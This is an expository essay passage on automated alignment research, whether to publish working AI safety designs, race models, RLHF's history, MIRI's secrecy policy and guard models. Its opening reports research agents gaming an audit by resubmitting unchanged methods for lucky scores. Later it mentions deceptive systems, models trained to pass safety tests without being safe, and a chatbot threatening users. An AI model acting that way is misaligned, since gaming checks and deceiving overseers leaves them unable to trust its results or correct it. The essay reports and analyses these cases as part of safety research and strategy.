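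Another test was closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, while the released model closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the normal training has many aims besides fixing the ten failures.

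Part of Karnofsky's forecast has come true. Turning known ideas into a working fix for a well-defined fault has become fast and cheap. Runs that started from a human idea did not do measurably better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

But the agents still relied on the earlier research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. People had also built the benchmarks, without which the agents would have had no goal to work toward. A single run with and without the survey is thin evidence, but it suggests that the tools built on early work.

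Karnofsky was also talking about theory, which this study did not test. No benchmark can score an account of what makes a mind safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such questions could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that they had failed to align. This could happen even with honest agents, and monitoring in this study caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of it an agent resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

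Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, the kind of training that weakened the charter most in the experiments by Baines's team. They also expect progress to slow on harder faults, which may appear only after a model has worked for days. The five agents made about 150 attempts per failure, or around 30 each, in at most two days. If every attempt needed a three-day trial, 30 in succession would take 90 days. More agents would shorten this only to the extent that they could work without each other's results. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's findings on sycophancy, again in a single run, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%.

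## Arguments and models for and against publishing a working safety design

Suppose a team found a safety design that worked on AGI and not only on small models. If the team were certain to build the first AGI, it could use the design without publishing it. Otherwise it would have to decide whether to give the design to its competitors, including careless ones. Nobody has faced this decision yet, so people argue about it from analogies and simple models.

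The most basic argument for release is that a safety design protects people only if the project that reaches AGI first uses it. If a team has a 5% chance of being first and keeps its design secret, the design offers no protection in the other 95% of cases.

### The discussion of secrecy in 2013

Yudkowsky's institute tried to spread its theory as widely as possible in 2001, but by 2013 it was keeping some of its research secret. Joshua Fox asked why, since the institute presumably wanted others to use its safety mechanisms. He also saw no reason to expect the institute's own AGI to be ahead of anyone else's.

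One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, probably Muehlhauser, replied that the institute had to decide case by case whether to publish. The colleague was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss one particular result. The institute planned to discuss low-risk questions in public. The colleague conceded that the institute's AGI design probably wouldn't have a lead, and hoped that the institute could influence whoever was leading the field 10 to 40 years later.

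Karnofsky raised the issue again in the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published. He asked whether MIRI, as the institute was by then called, should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about supplying public goods, meaning research that anyone could use. Nobody answered him directly, but several later remarks are relevant to the question.

Yudkowsky never had much hope of going to a random AGI project 30 years later and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have taken great care over safety from the start. It did not have to be MIRI's own, but it had to be far more careful than any he could see. If he was right, publishing a design would do little for careless builders because they couldn't use it.

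The main reason for secrecy, Muehlhauser said, was that people could use knowledge of Friendly AI to build AGI, and that somebody would. Yudkowsky agreed, citing his estimate that 90% of the work would go into building the rest of the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. A complete design would therefore be mostly a guide to building AGI. People at the institute had similarly told Fox that Friendliness research has to settle basic questions of architecture, and that another builder could use the answers to save a lot of effort.

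Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky. He wanted a large, decentralised field, comparable to string theory, which would have to work in the open. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could imagine a way for everyone to know how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to use it in certain ways until everyone was ready, often after a government took control of it. He suggested studying how often this had happened in the past. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians would understand AI well enough. He thought they could grasp the dangers of biotechnology but not those of nanotechnology, and that AI was even harder to understand.

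How much rivals can learn about building capable AI from a published safety design depends on the kind of design. MIRI expected to design an AI's architecture from scratch, so publishing its safety work would have meant publishing the AI's design. Developers of language models already know how to train capable networks, so a rival would learn much less from a better guard model or a cleaner set of training data. Still, a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions reliably would also make it more useful to a careless company.

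### Whether outsiders would find the mistakes

A team that believes its safety design works may be wrong. Bill Hibbard (2008), in *Open Source AI*, argued that this was a reason to publish the design of any superhuman AI. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly, because he thought nobody could prove what it would achieve when it acted on its intentions in the physical world. He thought the next best approach was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even if a proof were possible, he thought openness would help, because readers often find errors in published mathematical proofs, and outsiders could check whether the program met the conditions the proof assumed.

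Goertzel and Pitt drew the same argument from software development. They cited Linus's law, named after the creator of Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In their experience, a closed project rarely gets as much criticism as one whose code is public.

Suppose each competent reader has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. A team of five would find it about 10% of the time, while 200 readers would find it 98% of the time. But if nobody yet has the concepts needed to recognise the flaw, adding readers doesn't help. Yudkowsky worried most about flaws of that kind, which appear only when an AI becomes much more capable than anything people have tested.

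Readers also have to try to break the design. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that people who invented theories of Friendly AI almost never attacked them as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky replied that a field often does this even when its individual members don't, and Yudkowsky agreed that people have an incentive to criticise each other's theories. This is a fairly good argument for publication, since a secret project can hire clever critics but can't easily give them the career incentive that rival researchers have to find its mistakes.

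### Secrecy and concentrated power

Hibbard's other argument was political. People who design or fund superhuman AI will make decisions on everyone's behalf, much as elected officials do. Officials are tempted to serve themselves, and citizens restrain them partly by insisting on seeing what they do. Hibbard wanted law and public opinion to treat AI designers the same way, which he thought required an open-source design.

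He thought nuclear and biological weapons were a poor comparison, though he expected critics to bring them up because keeping their details secret has arguably benefited humanity. A small group that controls such weapons has good reasons not to use them, because using them destroys the economy it depends on. A group that controls advanced AI would become richer and stronger by using it selfishly, and could also use it to stop anyone else from building AI.

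Goertzel and Pitt similarly distrusted self-appointed elites, even virtuous ones. They pointed out that secrecy is also poor protection against malicious people, because outsiders can take over a secret group by force, its leaders can be corrupt, and a member can defect and take the group's knowledge along. They did not claim a rigorous argument for openness, and said that weighing the risks exactly would require too many assumptions.

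Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, applied these concerns to AI companies. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to automate their own research. Only a few dozen people would check whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought this group would most likely end up with a misaligned superhuman system that it believed was aligned. If the system were aligned, the same people would have unprecedented power.

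Kokotajlo previously opposed openness because he expected it to intensify the race to AGI. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected foreign governments to find out what was happening. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its work secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thought publishing the argument that a system is safe would give rivals little that could speed them up.

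A commenter objected that telling the public about AGI would not distribute power over it, because the power belongs to whoever chooses the system's goals. Companies, or a government that took them over, would still make that choice, and no existing procedure could reliably combine the wishes of all humanity. This is a strong objection to the hope that openness alone would make the outcome democratic. It weakens Kokotajlo's safety argument much less, because thousands of outside researchers could find faults without controlling the system's goals.

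### What careless and malicious builders might do

A careless builder might copy only the convenient parts of a published design. Suppose a design has five parts, all necessary, and a hurried company installs each part correctly with probability 0.8. The company gets all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). It might then trust its system more than it would have without the design, and give the system more access.

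A good design could also do harm if it were too easy to use. Developers with better safety methods may take on riskier work, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. If a method halves the chance of disaster per project from 4% to 2%, but persuades a company to run three such projects instead of one, the company's total risk rises from 4% to almost 6%. The company would also get the benefits of two more projects, so the safety research wouldn't be useless, but those benefits would go mostly to the company, while the whole world would share the extra risk.

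Malicious builders could also use a published design. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky asked what could still go wrong with a perfectly transparent machine that worked exactly as its owner wanted. Karnofsky answered that the wrong person might get hold of it and want the wrong things. This objection is stronger if the design makes an AI obey its user, because it would then help a dictator as much as anyone else. Yudkowsky's original Friendly AI was supposed to benefit people in general, so a dictator would have less use for it unless he could replace its goal and keep the rest of the design.

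Hibbard thought that competent people with good intentions would have to build AI faster than everyone else, and that their systems would then stop the harmful ones. He expected democratic governments to win this race because they control far more resources than anyone else. He also expected years or decades to pass between human-level AI and runaway self-improvement, which would give governments time to respond. If superhuman AI researchers can build their own successors within months, as some forecasters now expect, much of his answer fails.

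He also drew on his own experience with Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and described as the first open-source system for 3-D visualisation. None of the problems he had feared occurred, but visualisation software is of little use to malicious people.

Goertzel and Pitt offered better evidence on this point, noting that terrorist groups seldom use the information already public about many very dangerous technologies. They suggested that people who join such groups tend to lack the skill to turn published science into working systems. This protection may not last, because a capable AI system could supply the missing skill. It also hardly applies to governments and large companies, which have plenty of engineers.

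### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The disagreement is partly about what "openness" covers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided it into separate choices about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He also evaluated the short-term effects separately from the long-term ones.

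Bostrom thought almost any kind of openness helps in the short term. People can copy software and ideas at very little cost, so releasing them lets more people benefit. Over a somewhat longer period, openness could reduce investment if a law or custom prevented companies from profiting from their discoveries. A single developer that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress slightly, and he expected faster progress to be good on balance until AI became extremely advanced.

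His long-term conclusions depended on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon if it would greatly extend their lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about avoiding a catastrophe than about avoiding a few years' delay.

Bostrom thought openness would have only a modest effect on the speed of progress. He was more worried that it would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader can't slow down without losing the lead. He gave the example of a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer a year ahead can use this method and stay in front, but if a developer only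 three months ahead used it, a less careful team would overtake it. A method that made the AI run a hundred times slower would cause the same problem.

In this example, the timing of safety work affects the case for openness. A careful leader doesn't need much of a lead if builders can add safety during ordinary training with little extra work. But if they can only finish the safety work once the system is nearly complete, the leader needs a large lead, and publishing capability research does more harm.

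Bostrom also saw a long-term advantage in letting outsiders take part. A developer gets frequent, objective feedback about what its system can do but much less about whether the system is safe, so wishful thinking distorts its judgment of safety more than its judgment of capability. Outsiders can correct this, and they may care more about the public good than about winning. He noted that the effect might reverse for an exceptionally altruistic team, because less conscientious people could join and dilute its focus on safety.

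Some supporters of openness hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom replied that systems built from shared code might all have the same flaw. His objection also applies if every developer adopts one published safety design. If that design had a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw, ten companies using it would either all have the flaw or all be free of it. If they instead used ten independent designs of the same quality, the chance that every design was flawed would be one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one was flawed would be 65%. One shared design is therefore better if a single failure would be fatal, while varied designs are better if sound systems could contain a faulty one.

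He concluded that openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much about other things. A test for deception easily meets that condition, but Muehlhauser objected that a full design for Friendly AI would not.

Bostrom was less certain about science and source code. He thought developers could perhaps release them while advanced AI was still distant, because the information would spread before the final stage anyway, and stop as that stage approached. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not credibly promised to share the benefits of AGI. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, because it helps society prepare but might intensify the race. He considered openness about goals generally good, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners.

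### What race models predict

Bostrom's concern about close competition came partly from a mathematical model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first AI, each able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. According to the EA Forum's *AI race* entry, the model fits any technology that gives the first team a disproportionate share of the rewards and lets teams trade safety for speed.

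A version with two teams can be solved by hand. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Its speed is its capability minus *ks*, where *k* is the safety tax, and the faster team wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival, and at *e* = 1 it considers that as bad as a disaster.

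Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by going below *s* − Δ/*k*. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ/*k* to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/(*ke*)

The right-hand side is the highest level of safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1.

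| Situation | Lead Δ | Safety tax *k* | Enmity *e* | Safety of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Someone publishes a method that halves the tax | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same method also halves the lead | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| No new method, but less enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In this version, publishing a safety method helps if it lowers the safety tax by a larger proportion than it shrinks the lead. A method that lowers the safety tax without helping anyone build AI is clearly worth publishing. A method that halves both the tax and the lead leaves the danger unchanged. If the leader invented the method and enmity is at its maximum, the leader also gains nothing from giving it to its rival, because it could already reach a safety level of 0.6 as the method's only user.

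Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In a two-team example, *k* and *e* both equal 1, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning when they choose the same safety level, *s*. Raising *s* by 0.01 makes a victory 0.01 safer but lowers the chance of winning by about 0.01, and these effects balance at *s* = 0.5. If both teams know everything, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

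Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) reached a different result in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of states competing to introduce a dangerous military technology. States that learned they were far apart competed less, while states that learned they were close drastically reduced safety to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concluded that public information was generally less risky than private information. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The two-team version above is an extreme case, because the faster team always wins.

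These results are more relevant to Kokotajlo's proposals to publish capabilities than to the release of safety methods. A public ranking might frighten close rivals or reassure distant ones, and the models differ on which effect is larger. Kokotajlo would reply that the main rivals already know roughly where they stand.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it less dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds off unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly hostile and the trailing state is capable, it may risk deploying the technology while still behind. A large lead therefore does not guarantee safety, which weakens the case for using secrecy to protect the leader's advantage. Publishing a way to reduce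 the risk would help in both situations, because states could deploy the technology more safely without first discovering how.

All these models assume that a team willing to make the necessary sacrifices for safety can achieve it. This is unrealistic for AGI today, but reasonable if somebody has found a working design. The models leave out the possibility that a team uses the design incorrectly without noticing.

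### A worked comparison

A simpler model captures the choice facing a careful project that has a safety design. Let *q* be the chance that the careful project builds AGI first, *c* the chance that its system would be safe, and *o* the chance that another project's system would be safe. The chance of a good outcome is

P(good) = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *o*

All the figures below are invented.

| Decision | *q* | *c* | *o* | P(good) |
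|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the design secret | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Publish it, and others adopt it widely | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Publish it, and others adopt it poorly but use it to go faster | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | about 0.31 |

Publication has one benefit and one cost in this model. It makes other projects safer, and it makes the careful project less likely to win. If *q*′ and *o*′ are the values after publication, the total change is

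(1 − *q*′)(*o*′ − *o*) − (*q* − *q*′)(*c* − *o*)

Publication brings a benefit of 0.24 and a loss of 0.06 if adoption is wide, but a benefit of only 0.045 and a loss of 0.12 if adoption is poor. If publication lowers the careful project's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, it is worthwhile only if it raises the other projects' chance of being safe from 20% to at least 27.5%. If it lowers the careful project's chance of winning to 10%, the other projects' chance of being safe has to rise to 33%.

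Whether to publish depends heavily on how likely the design's holder is to build AGI first. A small institute with a 2% chance of building it first has a 21.2% chance of a good outcome if it keeps the design secret. Even if publication eliminated the institute's chance of winning, it would match that figure by raising the others' chance of being safe from 20% to 21.2%. A company with a 90% chance of winning has a 74% chance of a good outcome under secrecy. If publication reduced its chance of winning to 60% and raised the others' chance of being safe to 50%, the chance of a good outcome would fall to 68%.

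By this reasoning, the Singularity Institute's admission that it probably wouldn't have a lead was an argument for publishing. The institute could still have defended secrecy if it expected publication to make other projects less safe. For example, a published design might help careless builders reach AGI several years earlier, leaving them less time to learn how to control it. If that lowered *o* from 0.2 to 0.15, publishing would be a mistake for the small institute as well.

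The project may also be wrong about its own system. Suppose it believes *c* is 0.8, but the true value is 0.5. Secrecy then gives a 29% chance of a good outcome. If publication let outsiders find the errors and raise *c* to 0.8, the chance would be slightly better even with poor adoption, at about 31%. Hibbard's argument about many readers therefore matters most for an overconfident project, which is probably also the least likely to accept it.

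The model can include misuse by assuming that only a fraction *m* of the safe systems built by others go to owners who use them decently. This lowers the second term whether or not the project publishes. With wide adoption, publishing is still better if *m* is above about 31%. Someone who fears malicious owners therefore has a good argument against publishing only if they expect most of the likely winners to be malicious, or expect the design to attract new malicious ones.

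### Middle courses

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that publishing everything and publishing nothing would both be bad, and that developers should decide separately about each kind of information. She thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because rebuilding a system from a paper is hard. She also suggested publishing the code for an AI's objective without the code that optimises it, so the public could see what the system was for without being able to run it.

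This suggestion suits an AI with a written goal. A language model's training objective doesn't show what the network has learned to pursue, so the nearest equivalent is to publish the principles the developer used in training, along with tests of whether the model follows them.

| Course | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The project can stop if early parts of the design prove harmful | Others may get the important parts too late to use them |
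| Sharing with selected developers | Likely winners get the design, and most malicious users don't | It leaves out new competitors, and the selected group may leak the design or abuse its position |
| Publishing tests but not the design | Anyone can detect some dangerous systems, and the tests reveal little about how to build one | A builder who fails a test still doesn't know how to fix the system |

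The latest useful date for a staged release depends on how early in a project builders need the design. If they need it two years before they finish, releasing it one year before the first rival finishes is too late. If they can add it as a last step, the careful project can wait much longer, and rivals have less time to extract anything from it that speeds up their work. But nobody knows when the first rival will finish, and a secretive rival won't announce it.

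Selective sharing looks good in the worked model if few projects have a realistic chance of winning. Suppose the careful project has a 25% chance of being first, three selected rivals have 60% between them, and everyone else has 15%. If sharing raises the selected rivals' chance of being safe to 50% and everyone else's stays at 20%, the chance of a good outcome is 53%. That is close to the 56% from successful publication, and far fewer people receive the design.

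The careful project could ask for something in return for its safety design. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power for peaceful purposes and inspects them for signs of weapons work. The pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side loses by breaking it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A safety design would be an unusual thing to trade, because the leader also benefits when the laggard uses it and would endanger itself by withholding it.

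Published tests are the least risky of these options and help the least. A careful company can stop when its system fails, but a careless one can ignore the result or train the system to pass without making it safe. The publisher can make it harder to train for the test by releasing the method and some examples while keeping other questions private. Outsiders can then criticise the standard, and an independent tester can still use questions the system was not trained on.

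Kokotajlo's compromise combines several of these ideas. Companies would keep model weights closed but publish their internal capability scores and an up-to-date safety case. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without permission. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems. The compromise would provide much of the benefit that Hibbard expected from open source without letting everyone run the system, though the company would still make the decisions.

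Krakovna warned that it is hard to verify how much a company shares, and hard to enforce either complete openness or complete secrecy. She still thought the leading companies should agree on joint guidelines, because stating what they expect one another to share has little downside. Such guidelines would be most useful if companies agreed on them before anyone had a working design. A company that already had one would know whether it was ahead, and would probably argue for whichever rule suited its position.

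## What happened when safety work was published or withheld

Nobody has yet produced a safety design for AGI, but researchers have published or withheld many smaller results. Researchers can usually find out who used a published method, but its effect is much harder to determine because nobody can observe what would have happened if its inventors had withheld it.

### Training on human preferences

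In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the safety method that has spread furthest, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains an AI on people's judgments when nobody can write a formula for what they want.

1. The system makes two attempts at a task, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives the two attempts scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).
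3. The system practises, using the reward model's scores as its reward.
4. People compare some of the new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If the first attempt scores two points higher than the second, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose it. If the person chooses the other one, training narrows the gap. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well, it can score far more attempts than they could read. In one original experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

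Christiano gave his reasons later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to take the kind they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to fail eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a deceptive system might do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it would fail later. He developed the basic method partly to overcome that objection.

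The method took several years to reach a product. Christiano tried it on a language model in mid-2017, but the result didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, and the team finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and Ryan Lowe led the work to apply it to OpenAI's products.

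That work produced InstructGPT in 2022. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Other developers adopted RLHF or variants of it because it made their products better, so nobody had to persuade them to care about safety. One variant is direct preference optimization, the method used in several of the experiments described earlier.

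### Whether RLHF sped up AI

The main complaint against the research is that this same usefulness made AI more profitable, which attracted money and competitors and brought AGI closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano posted his defence, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

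Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time. He thought that training a model to imitate good conversations worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI released a chat assistant to a public that hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Habryka and Christiano eventually put their disagreement into weeks.

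| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The extra investment caused by ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano derived his first figure from a guess that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, so the two guesses are consistent, though he called both wild. The gap between the first and last rows exaggerates the disagreement, because the first covers one person's work and the last covers a whole product. If half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, Habryka's estimate for RLHF alone is about four to eight weeks.

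Much of the remaining gap comes from their different estimates of how much the money would speed up AGI. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano accepted that share once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and thought it might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. Habryka thought the $10 billion would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the same amount of average AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. He was particularly worried about drawing in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading AGI companies.

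Two comparisons offer evidence of how much RLHF itself contributed. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and the next version, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In tests Christiano had seen, the second was only modestly better, though OpenAI may also have changed the training data between versions. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for threatening and arguing with its users. Citing a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, he believed that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product that companies could sell and one they couldn't. Others in the discussion blamed poor training data, because the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

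Both comparisons may be right, because RLHF could improve a typical answer only slightly but make the worst answers much rarer. A company about to release a chatbot cares a great deal about the worst answers, so making them rarer would support Habryka on the commercial effect, even though the average scores support Christiano.

Christiano also argued that other people would have invented and used RLHF before long. One commenter objected that, by this reasoning, the work did no good either, because it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that starting early on RLHF allowed an early start on the harder problems behind it. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had gone badly with models of GPT-3's size. Methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, needed models about a hundred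 times larger than he had expected before they started giving interesting results. Researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime, so the early start helped less than he had hoped. This is an example of the nearsightedness Ord described, among researchers who were looking only a few years ahead.

He also argued that, regardless of who would have invented what, if safety researchers refuse to make AI do what people want, the public will underestimate what AI can do, and progress will be faster and more abrupt once companies notice. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of any delay. He compared the refusal to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. The comparison is a fair warning against deliberately keeping AI useless, but it is less convincing about competitors, because a company that has already started competing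 won't stop when the surprise wears off.

RLHF has also improved safety. It is one of the main reasons that commercial models decline dangerous requests and follow instructions, and it gave researchers working systems in which to study faults such as flattery and cheating. But publication spread the part of alignment that companies needed to sell a product. Christiano was mainly interested in how to train a system whose work people can't judge, and nobody had a solution to that problem to publish.

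### MIRI's decision not to publish

MIRI took the opposite course a year after Christiano's paper. In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI, at a time when researchers routinely posted their papers online.

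The policy mainly affected the second line of research, which MIRI had begun in 2017. MIRI was looking for a different foundation for machine learning that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. It did not expect the result to be faster or easier to use than existing methods, but wanted it to apply just as broadly.

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why he couldn't tell whether MIRI's results were safe to publish. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores an upper and a lower limit for each number. This shows how large an error could be but doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's results were like interval arithmetic, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify photographs by itself, but people relied on it heavily when they invented machine learning. If MIRI's results were like probability theory, publishing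 them might eventually help someone build unsafe AGI.

Soares thought the risk would be smaller if AGI was close, because an idea that takes ten years to turn into a capability can't speed up AGI that arrives in five. But people at MIRI disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

He gave several other reasons that had little to do with rivals:

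- Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead had begun to avoid having ideas. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, they said they could think more freely.
- Writing for outsiders took time, and few outsiders would benefit from half-finished thoughts. Soares compared MIRI's notes to the journals of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but left hundreds of pages that were of little use to other scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.
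- MIRI could publish a secret result later, but it could never withdraw a published one.

The first of these explains why the policy covered everything by default. If researchers have to decide whether an idea is dangerous before they mention it to a colleague, they have to judge ideas often and at an early stage. Under the new policy, they could talk freely inside the institute and put off that decision until somebody wanted to publish.

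Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, to judge them through joint work and to raise money from donors who couldn't see what they were paying for. It would also get less critical feedback from visitors and outside scientists. People working on the same problems elsewhere would lose MIRI's help, which he acknowledged was a real loss. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

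Recruitment held up at first. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three more research staff than at the end of 2017 and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. The harm to existing staff is harder to establish. In later online discussions, people who knew the institute argued about a norm against asking colleagues what they were working on. Some thought this was normal wherever people work on secret projects, and said that researchers often kept quiet because it was easier than tracking exactly what they were allowed to say. Others objected that the norm made the institute unpleasant and hid only who was working on a secret project, information that nobody could use to build an AI. One outside researcher whom MIRI funded continued to publish most results and said that the policy had no direct effect.

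MIRI said in December 2020 that its secret research had largely failed. In *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee speaking for himself said he considered the institute's older, mostly public work on the foundations of agency a clear success. He thought the big research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet at the time but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". A prospective donor complained that secrecy made it impossible to judge what MIRI had done with its money. The employee replied that people overestimated how much MIRI withheld for safety reasons, and that it had never produced a full public list of outputs and budgets.

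MIRI's published work went better than its secret project, but secrecy may not be the reason, because the secret project was also more ambitious and ambitious research usually fails. A stronger argument against the policy is that secrecy prevents harm only if the secret would have been useful to somebody, and by MIRI's account there was little to use. Secrecy also burdened the institute whether or not its results were dangerous. If the work had been published, outside critics might have recognised a dead end earlier, though Soares would say that most of them had never understood what MIRI was trying to do.

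### Guard models and auditing tools

Large developers have released many safety tools in the last few years. One of the more unusual is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that OpenAI released in October 2025. Most guard models learn a fixed set of rules during training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer writes the rules in ordinary language, and the model reads them each time it checks a message. A gaming forum, for example, could tell it to flag posts that explain how to cheat, then change the definition of cheating without retraining the model. The model also writes out its reasoning, so a developer can see why it flagged a post.

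OpenAI gave away the weights of its gpt-oss-safeguard models under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell them. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI said it wanted comments from researchers and people who work on online safety. It recommended the models for new or subtle harms for which a developer has few labelled examples. According to TechInformed, OpenAI developed the models from a tool it used internally, and the smaller one runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many small companies can afford. In OpenAI's own tests, the models were more accurate than its much larger GPT-5 model at applying several policies at once. But OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on plenty of labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that the models may be too slow or expensive to check every message.

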